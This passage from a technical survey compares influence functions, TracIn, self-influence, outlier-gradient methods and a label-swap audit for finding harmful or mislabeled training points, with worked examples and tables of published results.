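The average training point therefore has a score of zero, and a negative score alone does not show that a point is bad. Suppose the rule has removed the point 4.0. The other five points, 0.6 to 1.4, are all sound, and their mean of 1.0 is close to the validation point of 1.02. The validation gradient is now −0.02, so 0.6 has a score of −0.0016 and 0.8 has a score of −0.0008. Without a budget, the rule would remove both. The fit would move to 1.2, and the validation loss would rise from 0.0002 to 0.0162. Removing either point alone would also raise the loss, because the fit would overshoot 1.02.

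A point with a very large score can also be sound. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) uses nearly the same sort-and-remove rule to test how fragile economic findings are. In a microcredit trial with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks. Dropping one household changed it to +0.40, as predicted from its score, and dropping 15 produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03. Broderick and colleagues show that a few points can have this much influence even if the model is correct, and they do not conclude that these households' records were wrong.

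### Regularization and unfinished training

Most models in practice do not meet the conditions of the proof exactly. Many have a penalty on large parameters, $\frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $c$ sets its strength. Training then balances the data against the penalty, so the training gradients average $-c\,\hat\theta$ instead of zero. The scores add up to

$$-c\,\nabla L(V,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\hat\theta \;=\; c\,\frac{dL(V,\hat\theta)}{dc},$$

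where $H$ now includes the curvature of the penalty. The derivative on the right is the rate at which the validation loss rises as the penalty gets stronger. The sum is therefore positive if the penalty is too strong and negative if it is too weak. At the value of $c$ that minimizes the validation loss, the sum is zero again. Practitioners often tune the penalty on validation data, so the zero-sum result should still hold approximately for many regularized models.

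Unfinished training has a similar effect. If the average training gradient is $g$ when training stops, the scores add up to $\nabla L(V,\theta)^\top H^{-1}g$. A Newton step, which takes curvature into account, would move the parameters by $-H^{-1}g$, so the sum estimates how much one more step of this kind would lower the validation loss. The sum is positive if more training would help and negative if training has gone on too long. Many negative scores can therefore be a sign of a poorly chosen penalty or stopping point, which a practitioner can fix without deleting any data.

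### When the rule marks a whole class

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prediction Performance through Influence Measure*, object that the rule can mark every point in a class for removal. Their example is a logistic regression with one always-positive feature $x$, one weight $\beta$ and no intercept. If $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1 and $y$ is the label (0 or 1), the gradient of a training point is $(p-y)\,x$, which is negative in class 1 and positive in class 0. The score is this gradient multiplied by a number that is the same for all points. If that number is positive, every point in class 1 has a negative score and is removed, while every point in class 0, even an outlier, has a positive score and is kept.

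Each training gradient is a vector in a space with one dimension per parameter. The validation gradient and the Hessian define a plane through the origin of this space, and the training points whose gradients lie on one side of it have negative scores. Without a budget, the rule removes all of these points. Because the training gradients add up to zero, the plane passes through their mean, so the rule often removes a large part of the data. With one parameter, the space is a line, and in this example the gradients of the two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin.

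The same can happen with more features. In logistic regression, the arrow of a class 0 point points in the same direction as its list of features, and the arrow of a class 1 point points in the opposite direction. If all the features are positive, the arrows of each class lie close together, and one cut can separate the classes. This is also why every 1 scored as harmful and every 7 as helpful when Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian.

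The individual scores in the one-feature example are still correct. When the common factor is positive, $\beta$ is too large for the validation set. Removing a point from class 1 lowers $\beta$, while removing one from class 0 raises it and makes the validation loss worse, even if that point is an outlier. The rule fails because it removes all of class 1 at once. With only class 0 left, $\beta$ would fall without limit, and the model would predict class 0 for everything. The example is also extreme, because a model with positive features and no intercept assigns every point to the same class for any value of $\beta$.

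A budget stops the rule from deleting a whole large class, but the rule can still remove points mostly from one class. The budget moves the cut away from the center of the cloud, so the rule removes only an outer slice. Yu and colleagues tested this on two classes drawn from bell-shaped distributions, with 150 training points and 30 random seeds, and compared the rule with their own measure, FI. The table gives average test accuracy.

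| Points removed | Chhabra and colleagues' rule | FI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 20 | 93.4% | 96.2% |

A small budget limits the damage, but these results give no reason to use the rule on such data. In one run that Yu and colleagues plotted, the untrimmed model reached 96.3%, and the rule lowered this to 93.3% by removing points mainly from one class. The data contained no errors, so trimming had little to fix, but some points still had negative scores.

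FI measures how strongly a small change in a training point's features would affect the validation loss. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish helpful points from harmful ones and always needs a budget. Yu and colleagues used samples of 5,000 training points from the four real data sets, because accuracy with the full training sets was generally above 90%, which left little room for improvement. Removing points by FI improved accuracy on all four. Chhabra and colleagues' rule improved it on Adult and Bank, lowered it on CelebA and did no better than random removal on Jigsaw Toxicity.

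Scoring each class separately also guards against one-sided removal. Nahin and colleagues remove only points with negative scores for both classes. In the one-feature example, a larger $\beta$ always improves the fit to validation points in class 1 and worsens the fit to those in class 0, so no point scores negative for both and this version of the rule would remove nothing.

### Relabeling and reweighting

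Deleting a wrongly labeled point also discards its features, which may be useful. *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) changes the labels of harmful points instead. With two classes, flipping a point's label has a larger estimated effect than deleting the point, by a factor of $1/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the current label. Deletion removes the point's gradient, which is proportional to $1-q$. Flipping the label also adds a gradient in the opposite direction, proportional to $q$ on the same scale, so the total change is 1 instead of $1-q$.

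If the scores predict that deleting certain points will lower the loss, they also predict that flipping those points' labels will lower it further. Kong and colleagues prove this and extend it to more than two classes, but the proof assumes that the changes are small and that the points' effects add up. The predicted effect of flipping a label is the effect of deleting the point times a multiplier, which is 1.1 if the model gives the current label a probability of 0.1 and 10 if it gives a probability of 0.9. The multiplier is therefore largest where flipping is riskiest, because a label with a high probability is more likely to be correct.

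In Kong and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression, relabeling gave a lower test loss than deletion on nine of ten data sets and tied on the tenth. With a small neural network on CIFAR-10, relabeling raised the test loss from 1.16 to 1.26. The effect depended on the number of flipped labels. On 11,684 correctly labeled images of two handwritten digits, flipping 71 labels lowered the test loss from 0.0245 to 0.0207, but flipping 530 raised it to 0.0903. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, flipping 1,721 lowered the loss from 0.257 to 0.032.

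*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) measured how many training points must be relabeled or removed to change one prediction. On a loan data set, it took 67 relabeled points on average, compared with 440 deletions by the better of two removal methods. Relabeling a point thus has several times the effect of removing one, so mistakes in relabeling also do more harm.

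Automatic relabeling is likely to introduce errors when points score as harmful for reasons other than wrong labels. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, the ten training points most harmful to one misclassified handwritten digit all had flipped labels. For a chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, and some of the others were scans with odd patterns or artifacts. Automatic relabeling would have mislabeled the other seven. Koh and Liang avoided this problem in their spam experiment by using scores only to decide which emails to check first. They simulated a reviewer who corrected a label only if it was wrong.

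Reweighting is milder than deletion because it can reduce a point's weight without setting it to zero. In the example with six numbers, giving 4.0 a weight of about 0.03 would move the fit to exactly 1.02. This beats deletion by only 0.0002, and the gain comes from matching a single validation point. A more practical advantage is that the scores are more accurate for small changes in weight. In *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, Li and Liu compute a separate weight for each training point from its influence on fairness and accuracy. Linear programming can also find weights that serve several classes at once.

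Wang and colleagues remove points at random, with a higher probability for points with more harmful scores. Points with scores near zero, whose signs are the least certain, therefore have almost equal chances of being kept. They compared this with a fixed cutoff at zero on 14 data sets, using logistic regression and keeping 95% of the data with every sampling method. The fixed cutoff gave a lower test loss than the full training set on five data sets and a higher one on nine. The best random version gave a lower loss on 12, though most of the gains were small.

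### Choosing the budget

Chhabra and colleagues set a different limit on removals for each experiment, mostly between 2.5% and 10% of the training points, and give no general rule for choosing it. The right limit depends on how much of the data is bad, as the results for relabeling show.

Removing every point with a negative score can work when the labels are very noisy. Haddad and Ghosh (2019), in *Learning More From Less*, trained a search engine's ranking model on labels from a simple automatic ranker that was often wrong. They removed all the points with negative scores, about half the training set, and retrained. A standard measure of ranking quality rose from 0.261 to 0.297. The baseline model used a different loss function, which may explain some of this gain.

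Yang, Pani and Zhang (2025), in *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?*, used a similar cutoff to choose new data. They scored 2,768 extra movie-review examples and added only the 60% with positive scores to the training set. Test accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 62.7% after adding all of them and 61.4% after adding none.

Before retraining, a practitioner can calculate the most that a given budget could achieve according to the scores. Let $s$ be the root mean square of the $n$ scores, and suppose that they add up to zero. A bound from Broderick and colleagues then implies that removing a share $\alpha$ of the points cannot lower the predicted loss by more than

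$$n\,s\,\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

In the example with six numbers, the limit for one removal is 0.205 and the prediction is 0.200. If the limit for a real data set is negligible, trimming is unlikely to be worth the effort.

If the limit is large enough, the practitioner can retrain with several budgets, such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and compare the results on held-out data. The practitioner scores and sorts the points only once, so each extra budget requires one more training run. This tuning may make a large difference. Kong and colleagues tuned all the methods they compared, and deletion did better than the full training set on seven of ten data sets. Both they and Wang and colleagues tested deletion on Covertype. The full set gave a test loss of 0.694 in both papers, while deletion gave 0.684 in Kong and colleagues' experiments and 0.775 in Wang and colleagues'.

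The data for this comparison should be separate from the test set and the examples used for scoring. The scoring set also needs to be large enough. Kong and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in their digit data and relabeled points using scores from only 100 validation images. The retrained model had a loss of 0.068 on those images but 0.343 on the test set. With 1,000 validation images, the test loss fell to 0.085.

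## TracIn and other gradient scores compared with influence functions

Influence functions use only the final parameters, and in deep networks they often fail to predict the effect of retraining. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It adds up how much the steps on one point during training lowered the loss on another, and it needs no Hessian. One can also use a variant to look for wrong labels without validation data.

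### From training steps to a score

Suppose that training uses one point per step. Step $t$ takes the point $z_t$ and moves the parameters against that point's gradient, with step size $\eta_t$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t).$$

The step also changes the loss on a validation point $v$, and all of that change is due to $z_t$. The idealized TracIn score of a training point $z$ is the total drop over the steps that used it:

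$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z,v)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[L(v,\theta_t)-L(v,\theta_{t+1})\big].$$

A positive score means the steps on $z$ lowered the loss on $v$, so $z$ is helpful if its score is positive and harmful if it is negative, as with influence scores. Each step uses exactly one training point, so the scores of all the points add up to the loss on $v$ at the start of training minus the loss at the end, because the losses in between cancel.

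Suppose the fit to the six training numbers from before starts at 0 and goes through them once in ascending order, with a step size of 0.2. With the validation point at 1.02, the validation loss falls from 0.520 to 0.067. The five ordinary points score between 0.062 and 0.115. The outlier, 4.0, comes last, pushes the fit from 0.73 to 1.38 and scores −0.025. The six scores add up to 0.454, the total drop in validation loss. If 4.0 came first, it would score +0.496, because it would move the fit from 0 to 0.8.

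Influence scores sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss, so some sound points nearly always have negative scores. Idealized TracIn scores sum to the total drop in validation loss over training, so their average is positive whenever training has lowered that loss. A negative TracIn score means that the steps on a point raised the validation loss on balance in that run. A positive score is weaker evidence than it looks, because early steps on a harmful point can lower the loss by moving the parameters in a direction in which almost any point would have moved them, as happens with 4.0 when it comes first.

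Computing the loss on $v$ before and after every step would take too long, and $v$ would have to be known during training. For small steps, the slope of the loss gives nearly the same answer:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,v)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(v,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

If each step uses a batch of $b$ points, each point gets $1/b$ of this amount. On handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual loss changes per step.

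Even this version needs the parameters at every step. Most training programs save them only now and then, as checkpoints. If the program passes through the data once between checkpoints, the score becomes

$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{CP}}(z,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(v,\theta_{t_i})^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i}),$$

where $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$ are the checkpoints. This treats every point as if training had visited it at each checkpoint, so the order of the data within a pass no longer matters. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from stages where the loss is falling steadily. At the very start the loss fluctuates, and after convergence the gradients are tiny. On the digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did.

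### Dropping a point and tracing it

An influence function estimates how the model would differ without a training point, while TracIn measures the point's effect during the actual training run. Suppose a data set contains the same wrongly labeled photograph twice. Retraining without one copy changes little, because the network still learns the wrong label from the other, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect close to zero. TracIn scores each copy by the effect of the training steps that used it. Pruthi and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer TracIn, and also point out that it does not assume training has reached an optimum.

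TracIn does not predict the result of retraining, which is what matters for trimming. If a point were removed from the training data, every later training step would start from slightly different parameters and have a slightly different effect, and TracIn does not account for this. Its scores are better read as a ranking of possibly harmful points than as estimates of how much deleting each one would improve the model.

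### Self-influence, where high scores mark the suspects

Setting $v=z$ gives a point's self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss. In TracIn, each term becomes $\eta_i\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\rVert^2$, the step size times the squared length of the gradient. This is never negative, so the negative-score rule would remove nothing, and a practitioner has to choose how many of the highest-scoring points to inspect or remove.

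Mislabeled points have high self-influence scores because their labels conflict with what the model learns from similar points. The model can fit them only by memorizing them, which takes large gradients. The 2026 paper *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* treats a point's memorization score as a form of self-influence. This score is the change in the model's prediction for that point when training includes it. Rare but correctly labeled examples can also need memorizing, so a high score does not prove that a label is wrong.

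Pruthi and colleagues tested self-influence on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the correct labels, then changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class that the network rated most likely. A network trained on the altered data reached a test accuracy of 87.0%, down from 93.4% with the correct labels. Ranking the training examples by TracIn placed over 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of the list. Influence functions and representer points, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from training points, placed less than 50% there.

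That result made TracIn a standard baseline, but the difference in formulas may not explain all of its lead over influence functions. TracIn used checkpoints from throughout training, while the influence functions used only the final network, which had already fitted 99.6% of the training labels. The mislabeled images TracIn found also depended on the checkpoint, with more deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more trucks at epoch 150. In the digit experiment by Panda and colleagues, TracIn's average lead over influence functions was only about 4 percentage points.

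The simplest alternative is to rank points by their training loss. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis, but Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, got better results from the loss on three time-series data sets. With 10% of the labels flipped, the top 10% of the loss ranking contained 94%, 88% and 71% of the wrong labels, compared with 84%, 81% and 46% for the best influence-function rankings. With half the labels flipped, the loss no longer had an advantage on two data sets, where the models had not learned the task. Koh and Liang had found that influence worked better than the loss on spam emails, so neither score is reliably better.

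Removing examples with high influence scores can also improve a model when the scores are no better than chance at finding wrong labels. Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, trained a small language model to tell whether one sentence follows from another. After they added random label noise, removing the 5–10% of examples with the highest TracIn self-influence gave a small but consistent gain. The removed examples included about as few wrong labels as a random selection would, so the gain must have come from something other than removing wrong labels.

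Self-influence scores may also need rescaling. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divides each score by a sum of top-ranked scores. The best results came from using the top 10 for one network and the top 100 for another. A signed score avoids some of these problems if some errors are already known, such as the misclassified test images in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*.

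### Can a point's own gradient decide its sign?

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, leave out both the Hessian and the validation data. Their method, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has four steps:

1. Compute each training point's gradient at the final parameters, usually for the last layer only.
2. Run an outlier detector on these gradients.
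3. Remove the $k$ most unusual points.
4. Retrain.

One version uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to separate from the rest. The two simpler versions flag points with long gradients, measuring length by the sum of the absolute values of the entries (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). The L2 version gives the same ranking as TracIn self-influence at a single checkpoint.

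The argument for the method starts from the influence formula. The validation gradient and the inverse Hessian are the same for every training point, so only the point's own gradient changes its score. Chhabra and colleagues conclude that this gradient has a "decisive role" in whether a point is beneficial or detrimental. They add that harmful points should appear as outliers among the gradients because such points are a small minority.

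Both steps fail on the six numbers if the validation point moves from 1.02 to 1.8. The fit stays at 1.5 and the training gradients stay the same, but the validation gradient changes from 0.48 to −0.3. The score for the point 4.0 changes from −0.200 to +0.125, and all five other points become harmful. Retraining confirms these signs. An outlier detector would still pick 4.0, which is now the only helpful point. The shared factors determine which end of the ranking is harmful, even though they can't rank the points by themselves.

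The method therefore finds unusual points, which are often harmful when the validation data resemble most of the training data and the unusual points are mostly mistakes. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that the validation gradient carries information their method lacks, and suggest a detector that treats validation points as normal examples. They tested this detector with the test set as the normal examples, so the results do not show how it would perform with separate validation data.

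Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, keep the validation gradient. Their score, Inner Product, is the dot product of the validation gradient and the training point's gradient, which is TracIn computed with only the final model. It is positive when the two gradients are less than 90° apart and negative when they are more than 90° apart. An influence function first multiplies the validation gradient by the inverse Hessian, which rotates it by some angle $\alpha$. If training gradients pointed in random directions, the two scores would have opposite signs for a fraction $\alpha/180°$ of the points.

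For logistic regression on toy data, the angle $\alpha$ was 0.66°, so the two scores were almost interchangeable. For a small neural network it was 94.36°, so the two scores would disagree on about half the points. Inner Product still separated the wrong labels from the correct ones in that network, while the influence scores mixed them, so Inner Product cannot have succeeded by approximating the influence function. The likely cause of the angle above 90° is negative curvature in the Hessian, because a matrix with only positive curvature never turns a vector by 90° or more.

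### Small differences on noisy image labels

Chhabra and colleagues first tested their method on two interlocking half-moons, with 250 training points (20 of them mislabeled) and 100 test points. The table shows how accurately each method distinguished wrong labels from right ones, and the network's test accuracy after removal and retraining.

| Method | Detection accuracy | Test accuracy after removal |
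|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 90% |
| Influence function, exact Hessian | 90% | 90% |
| TracIn, final checkpoint | 82% | 91% |
| DataInf | 82% | 91% |
| Self-influence with DataInf | 90% | 87% |
| Outlier gradients, isolation forest | 96% | 96% |
| Outlier gradients, L1 or L2 | 98% | 87% |

Calling every label correct would give a detection accuracy of 92%, which the outlier methods beat but none of the baselines did. However, the outlier methods with the best detection made the network worse, while the isolation forest, which misjudged five more data points, improved it by six percentage points. With so few data points, this could be due to which particular ones each method removed.

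CIFAR-10N is a harder test because its labeling mistakes come from people. Three annotators labeled each CIFAR-10 training image. The "aggregate" labels follow the majority and are 9.0% wrong, the "random" labels come from one annotator and are 17.2% wrong, and the "worst" labels use a wrong label whenever any annotator gave one and are 40.2% wrong. CIFAR-100N has 100 classes, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong. Chhabra and colleagues removed 5% of the images with each method, then retrained a ResNet-34, a common image network, five times. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

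| Method | Aggregate | Random | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 90.9 | 89.2 | 82.3 | 57.4 |
| TracIn, final checkpoint | 91.5 | 90.0 | 83.4 | 60.7 |
| LiSSA | 91.5 | 90.1 | 83.4 | 60.5 |
| DataInf | 91.5 | 90.1 | 83.4 | 60.7 |
| Self-influence with LiSSA | 92.1 | 89.6 | 83.0 | 59.5 |
| Low confidence in the given label | 91.4 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 60.5 |
| Outlier gradients, L1 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 60.3 |
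| Outlier gradients, L2 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 83.0 | 61.4 |
| Outlier gradients, isolation forest | 91.4 | 90.2 | 83.7 | 61.0 |

Every method did better than no removal, and most were within about a percentage point of each other. Some version of outlier gradients was best in each column, but the best version varied, and a practitioner would not know in advance which to pick. The order also changes with other budgets. On the worst labels, the highest accuracy across budgets from 2.5% to 12.5% was 84.51%, from LiSSA. The comparison also has no control that removes 5% of the images at random.

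The baselines were also at a disadvantage because Chhabra and colleagues computed their scores against the training loss instead of a validation loss. The gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum, so every such score would be zero there, and any nonzero scores depend on how far training was from reaching it. They also computed TracIn from only the last checkpoint, which Pruthi and colleagues had warned could be noisy. Speed is a weak reason to choose any of these methods, because the slowest took only about half a minute on CIFAR-10N once the gradients were available.

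Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison that included TracIn with checkpoints, removing the 5% of training examples scored as most harmful. On four of five noisy data sets, TracIn left the network less accurate than removing nothing. Averaged over the five, accuracy was 80.1% with TracIn, 80.9% without removal, 82.3% with Inner Product and 82.5% with self-influence from the final model. Averaging Inner Product over five randomly perturbed copies of the model gave 82.9%. Yang and colleagues argue that early checkpoints are too different from the final model.

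This does not necessarily contradict Pruthi and colleagues' success with several checkpoints, because the two papers use them for different purposes. Yang and colleagues removed points whose signed scores predicted harm to a validation set, and an early model's validation gradient may be a poor guide to what would improve the final model. Pruthi and colleagues used self-influence to find mislabeled points, and an early model helps with that because it has not yet memorized the wrong labels.

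### The label-swap audit

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) try to solve the problem of memorization. Once a network has fitted a wrong label, its prediction agrees with that label, and the example's loss, gradient and self-influence are all small. Their label-swap audit measures how the gradient is spread over the parameters, regardless of its size.

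Let $g_i(y)$ be the gradient for example $i$ with label $y$, restricted to certain layers in the last four blocks of the network. The gradient allocation is

$$q_i(y)=\frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1},$$

with absolute values taken entry by entry. The entries of the allocation add up to 1. Let $\mu_c$ be the average allocation of the examples labeled $c$, leaving out example $i$ from the average for its own label. The margin measures how much better the allocation matches the average for its label than that of any other class:

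$$m_i(y)=\cos\big(q_i(y),\mu_y\big)-\max_{c\neq y}\cos\big(q_i(y),\mu_c\big).$$

The audit finds the other class $a_i$ whose average is closest and recomputes the gradient as if $a_i$ were the label. It flags the example if $m_i(a_i)>m_i(y_i)$, so there is no threshold to tune.

When a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", the gradient in each of these layers combines the layer's inputs, which reflect the picture, with an error signal that depends on the label. Fitting the label shrinks the error signal, but dividing by the gradient's total size cancels that shrinkage. The resulting gradient combines a cat's inputs with a dog's error signal and matches neither class well. Relabeling the picture "cat" makes the error signal consistent with the inputs, so the margin rises and the audit flags the example.

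Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, in 22 settings with human, web or artificial label errors. They trained five networks per setting and usually audited 5,000 training images for each. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table gives the AUC for ViT-S after 40 epochs, or passes through the data, when the network had fitted almost all of its wrong labels. In the column for random flips, 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong.

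| Score | Aggregate | Random | Worst | 60% random flips | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, final model | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Self-influence, final model | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.747 | 0.734 | 0.797 |
| Label-swap audit, final model | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.995 | 0.912 |
| TracIn self-influence, five checkpoints | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.842 | 0.920 |
| Confident learning | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.984 | 0.925 |
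| Loss after epoch 2 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.932 |

On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, loss, gradient norm and self-influence drop to 0.73–0.76 across the two networks, while the audit stays at 0.95–0.97 and TracIn, computed over five checkpoints, at 0.93–0.95. The audit averages 0.949 over all 22 settings and TracIn averages 0.935, but the difference is not statistically significant. The audit beat every other score that uses only the final model in each of the 22 settings.

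The last row suggests using the plain training loss from an epoch 2 checkpoint as an option that takes less compute. It did better than TracIn in every column, and on the human labels it also beat the audit of the final model and confident learning. Much of TracIn's strength in this task may come from using checkpoints saved before the model memorized the errors.

Confident learning avoids the problem of memorization in another way. It splits the training data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no model predicts labels it was trained on. Here that required four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 14 seconds to audit 5,000 images.

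The audit may have made self-influence look worse than it is in general, because neither of its image networks has batch normalization, which rescales signals within a network using averages over the batch. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found that wrong labels stood out more by their final gradient norms in networks with batch normalization than in networks without it. The choice of layers also matters. When the audit's scores were computed from the last layer alone, their average AUC fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 at the end, so scores that use only last-layer gradients may miss much of the signal in a network that has memorized the wrong labels.

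### Removing the flagged images

The share of labels that the audit flags is also an estimate of the share that are wrong. This estimate equals $\rho R/P$, where $\rho$ is the true share of wrong labels, $R$ is the fraction of wrong labels that the audit finds, and $P$ is the fraction of its flags that are right. For the fully trained ViT-S on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the audit flagged 28.9% of the images, while 39.4% had wrong labels. It found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were right. On clean CIFAR-10, it flagged 0.2%. The estimate is therefore a useful lower limit for a fully trained model.

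Li and colleagues audited the whole training set, removed the flagged images and retrained the model. Accuracy rose in all 22 settings, by an average of 11.6 percentage points and a maximum of 47. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. On clean data, the audit removed at most 1.2% of the images, and accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points.

The table compares ways of choosing which images to remove, using ViT-S. Removal by loss took out as many images as the audit did, while the number removed by confident learning was set by the method itself.

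| Labels | No removal | Random | By loss | Audit | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 94.6% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10N random | 91.0% | 91.2% | 93.7% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 72.1% | 73.0% | 81.0% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random flips | 48.1% | 49.9% | 75.5% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100N | 68.9% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
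| CIFAR-100, 60% random flips | 54.1% | 54.8% | 79.8% | 86.9% | 83.2% |
| Average of 11 settings | 77.3% | 77.5% | 85.8% | 90.2% | 90.3% |

The audit and confident learning tie on average. Confident learning did better in all six settings with human or web labels, though by only 0.1 points on the web labels, and the audit did better in four of the five with random flips. Real annotators' errors are more common in practice than random flips, so someone who can run four extra trainings has a reason to prefer confident learning. However, confident learning also removed up to 2.8 times as many images, and 84.6% of those it removed were mislabeled, compared with 93.7% for the audit and 75.3% for the loss.

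These gains are much larger than the one or two points that other methods achieved on CIFAR-10N, mostly because of how much data was removed and how long the networks were trained, rather than the score. The audit removed 30% of the images, whereas removing 5% of a data set with 40% wrong labels can eliminate at most an eighth of the errors. Li and colleagues also trained well past the point of best test accuracy so that the networks would memorize the wrong labels. Stopping earlier gives a better starting model, which leaves less to gain from removing data.

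### Harder errors and text

Annotators often confuse similar classes, so Li and colleagues also relabeled 40% of the examples in affected classes as a fixed similar class, such as trucks as automobiles. The audit's AUC was 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100. TracIn's AUC fell to 0.909 and 0.709, and confident learning's to 0.919 and 0.691. When a large share of one class has the same wrong label, a model can learn the mistake as a rule without memorizing individual examples.

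The audit has more trouble with ambiguous images. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 images. Li and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen label per image, which made about 5% of the labels wrong, mostly on images that people disagree about. The audit of ViT-S found only 24% of these errors. Its AUC was 0.900, compared with 0.962 for TracIn and 0.981 for confident learning.

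Across nine text-classification settings, the audit's average AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.760 for TracIn and 0.564 for the loss. Li and colleagues did not retrain the text models after removal, so it is unknown whether removing examples based on flags of this quality would improve them.

The audit can also run without the owner handing over the data. For $K$ classes, the owner computes $2K+4$ numbers per example, which is 24 for CIFAR-10, and sends them to the auditor with a few class totals. This protects the data well, though without a formal guarantee. When Li and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from these numbers, its reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the average image of the class. It picked out the right image among 1,000 in 0.67% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

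### Choosing a score

The choice between influence functions and gradient scores such as TracIn depends mostly on what was saved from training and on whether the goal is to find wrong labels or to improve performance on particular validation data.

| What is available | Suitable score | Cost beyond the original training |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint from before memorization | Training loss at that checkpoint | One pass without gradients |
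| Several checkpoints | TracIn self-influence | Gradients for every example at each checkpoint |
| Only the final network | Label-swap audit | Two to five minutes for 50,000 images |
| The training recipe and spare computing time | Confident learning | Four further trainings in these tests |
| A linear model and trusted validation data | Influence function | One small Hessian |
| A deep network and trusted validation data | Inner Product | Validation gradient and one gradient per example |

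The methods in the first four rows are for finding wrong labels, and they will miss correctly labeled points that do harm because they come from another distribution. Only the methods in the last two rows use validation data and can give such points a negative score. For a deep network, a negative score is only weak evidence that a point is harmful, so it is worth an extra training run to compare the result with removing the same number of points at random.

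## Why removing many points differs from the sum of single removals

Trimming adds up single-point scores, which assumes that removing one point does not change the influence of the others. Linear regression is a good test of this assumption because the effect of removing any set of points has an exact formula. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, used linear regression to study methods that score, sort and remove points, including the rule of Chhabra and colleagues, and proved that these methods can fail even on this simple model.

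### The missing leverage factor

The influence function has some error even when only one point is removed, because it omits the division by $1-h$ in Cook's formula, where $h$ is the point's leverage. The true change in the fit is therefore $1/(1-h)$ times the estimate. At a leverage of 0.01 the estimate is 1% too small, but at 0.9 it is a tenth of the true value. The leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is small when there are many more points than parameters. The error is concentrated in a few extreme points, which are often the ones worth finding.

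In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) scattered 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1, then added one point a million units away in both x and y, which changed the fitted slope to almost +1. They used influence functions to find the point whose removal would lower the slope most, and got one of the 1,000 ordinary points instead of the outlier. The outlier's score is small because the fitted line passes almost exactly through it, so its residual is close to zero, and because the other factor in the score shrinks as the point moves further away. Dividing the score by $1-h$, where $h$ is the point's leverage, corrects the error because $1-h$ is also tiny for the outlier.

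*Rescaled Influence Functions* extends the correction to other models. In logistic regression, a point with inputs $x$ and predicted probability $p$ has leverage $p(1-p)\,x^\top H^{-1}x$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The corrected score is the ordinary score divided by one minus this leverage. The correction never changes a score's sign, so it can change which points trimming removes only when there is a budget.

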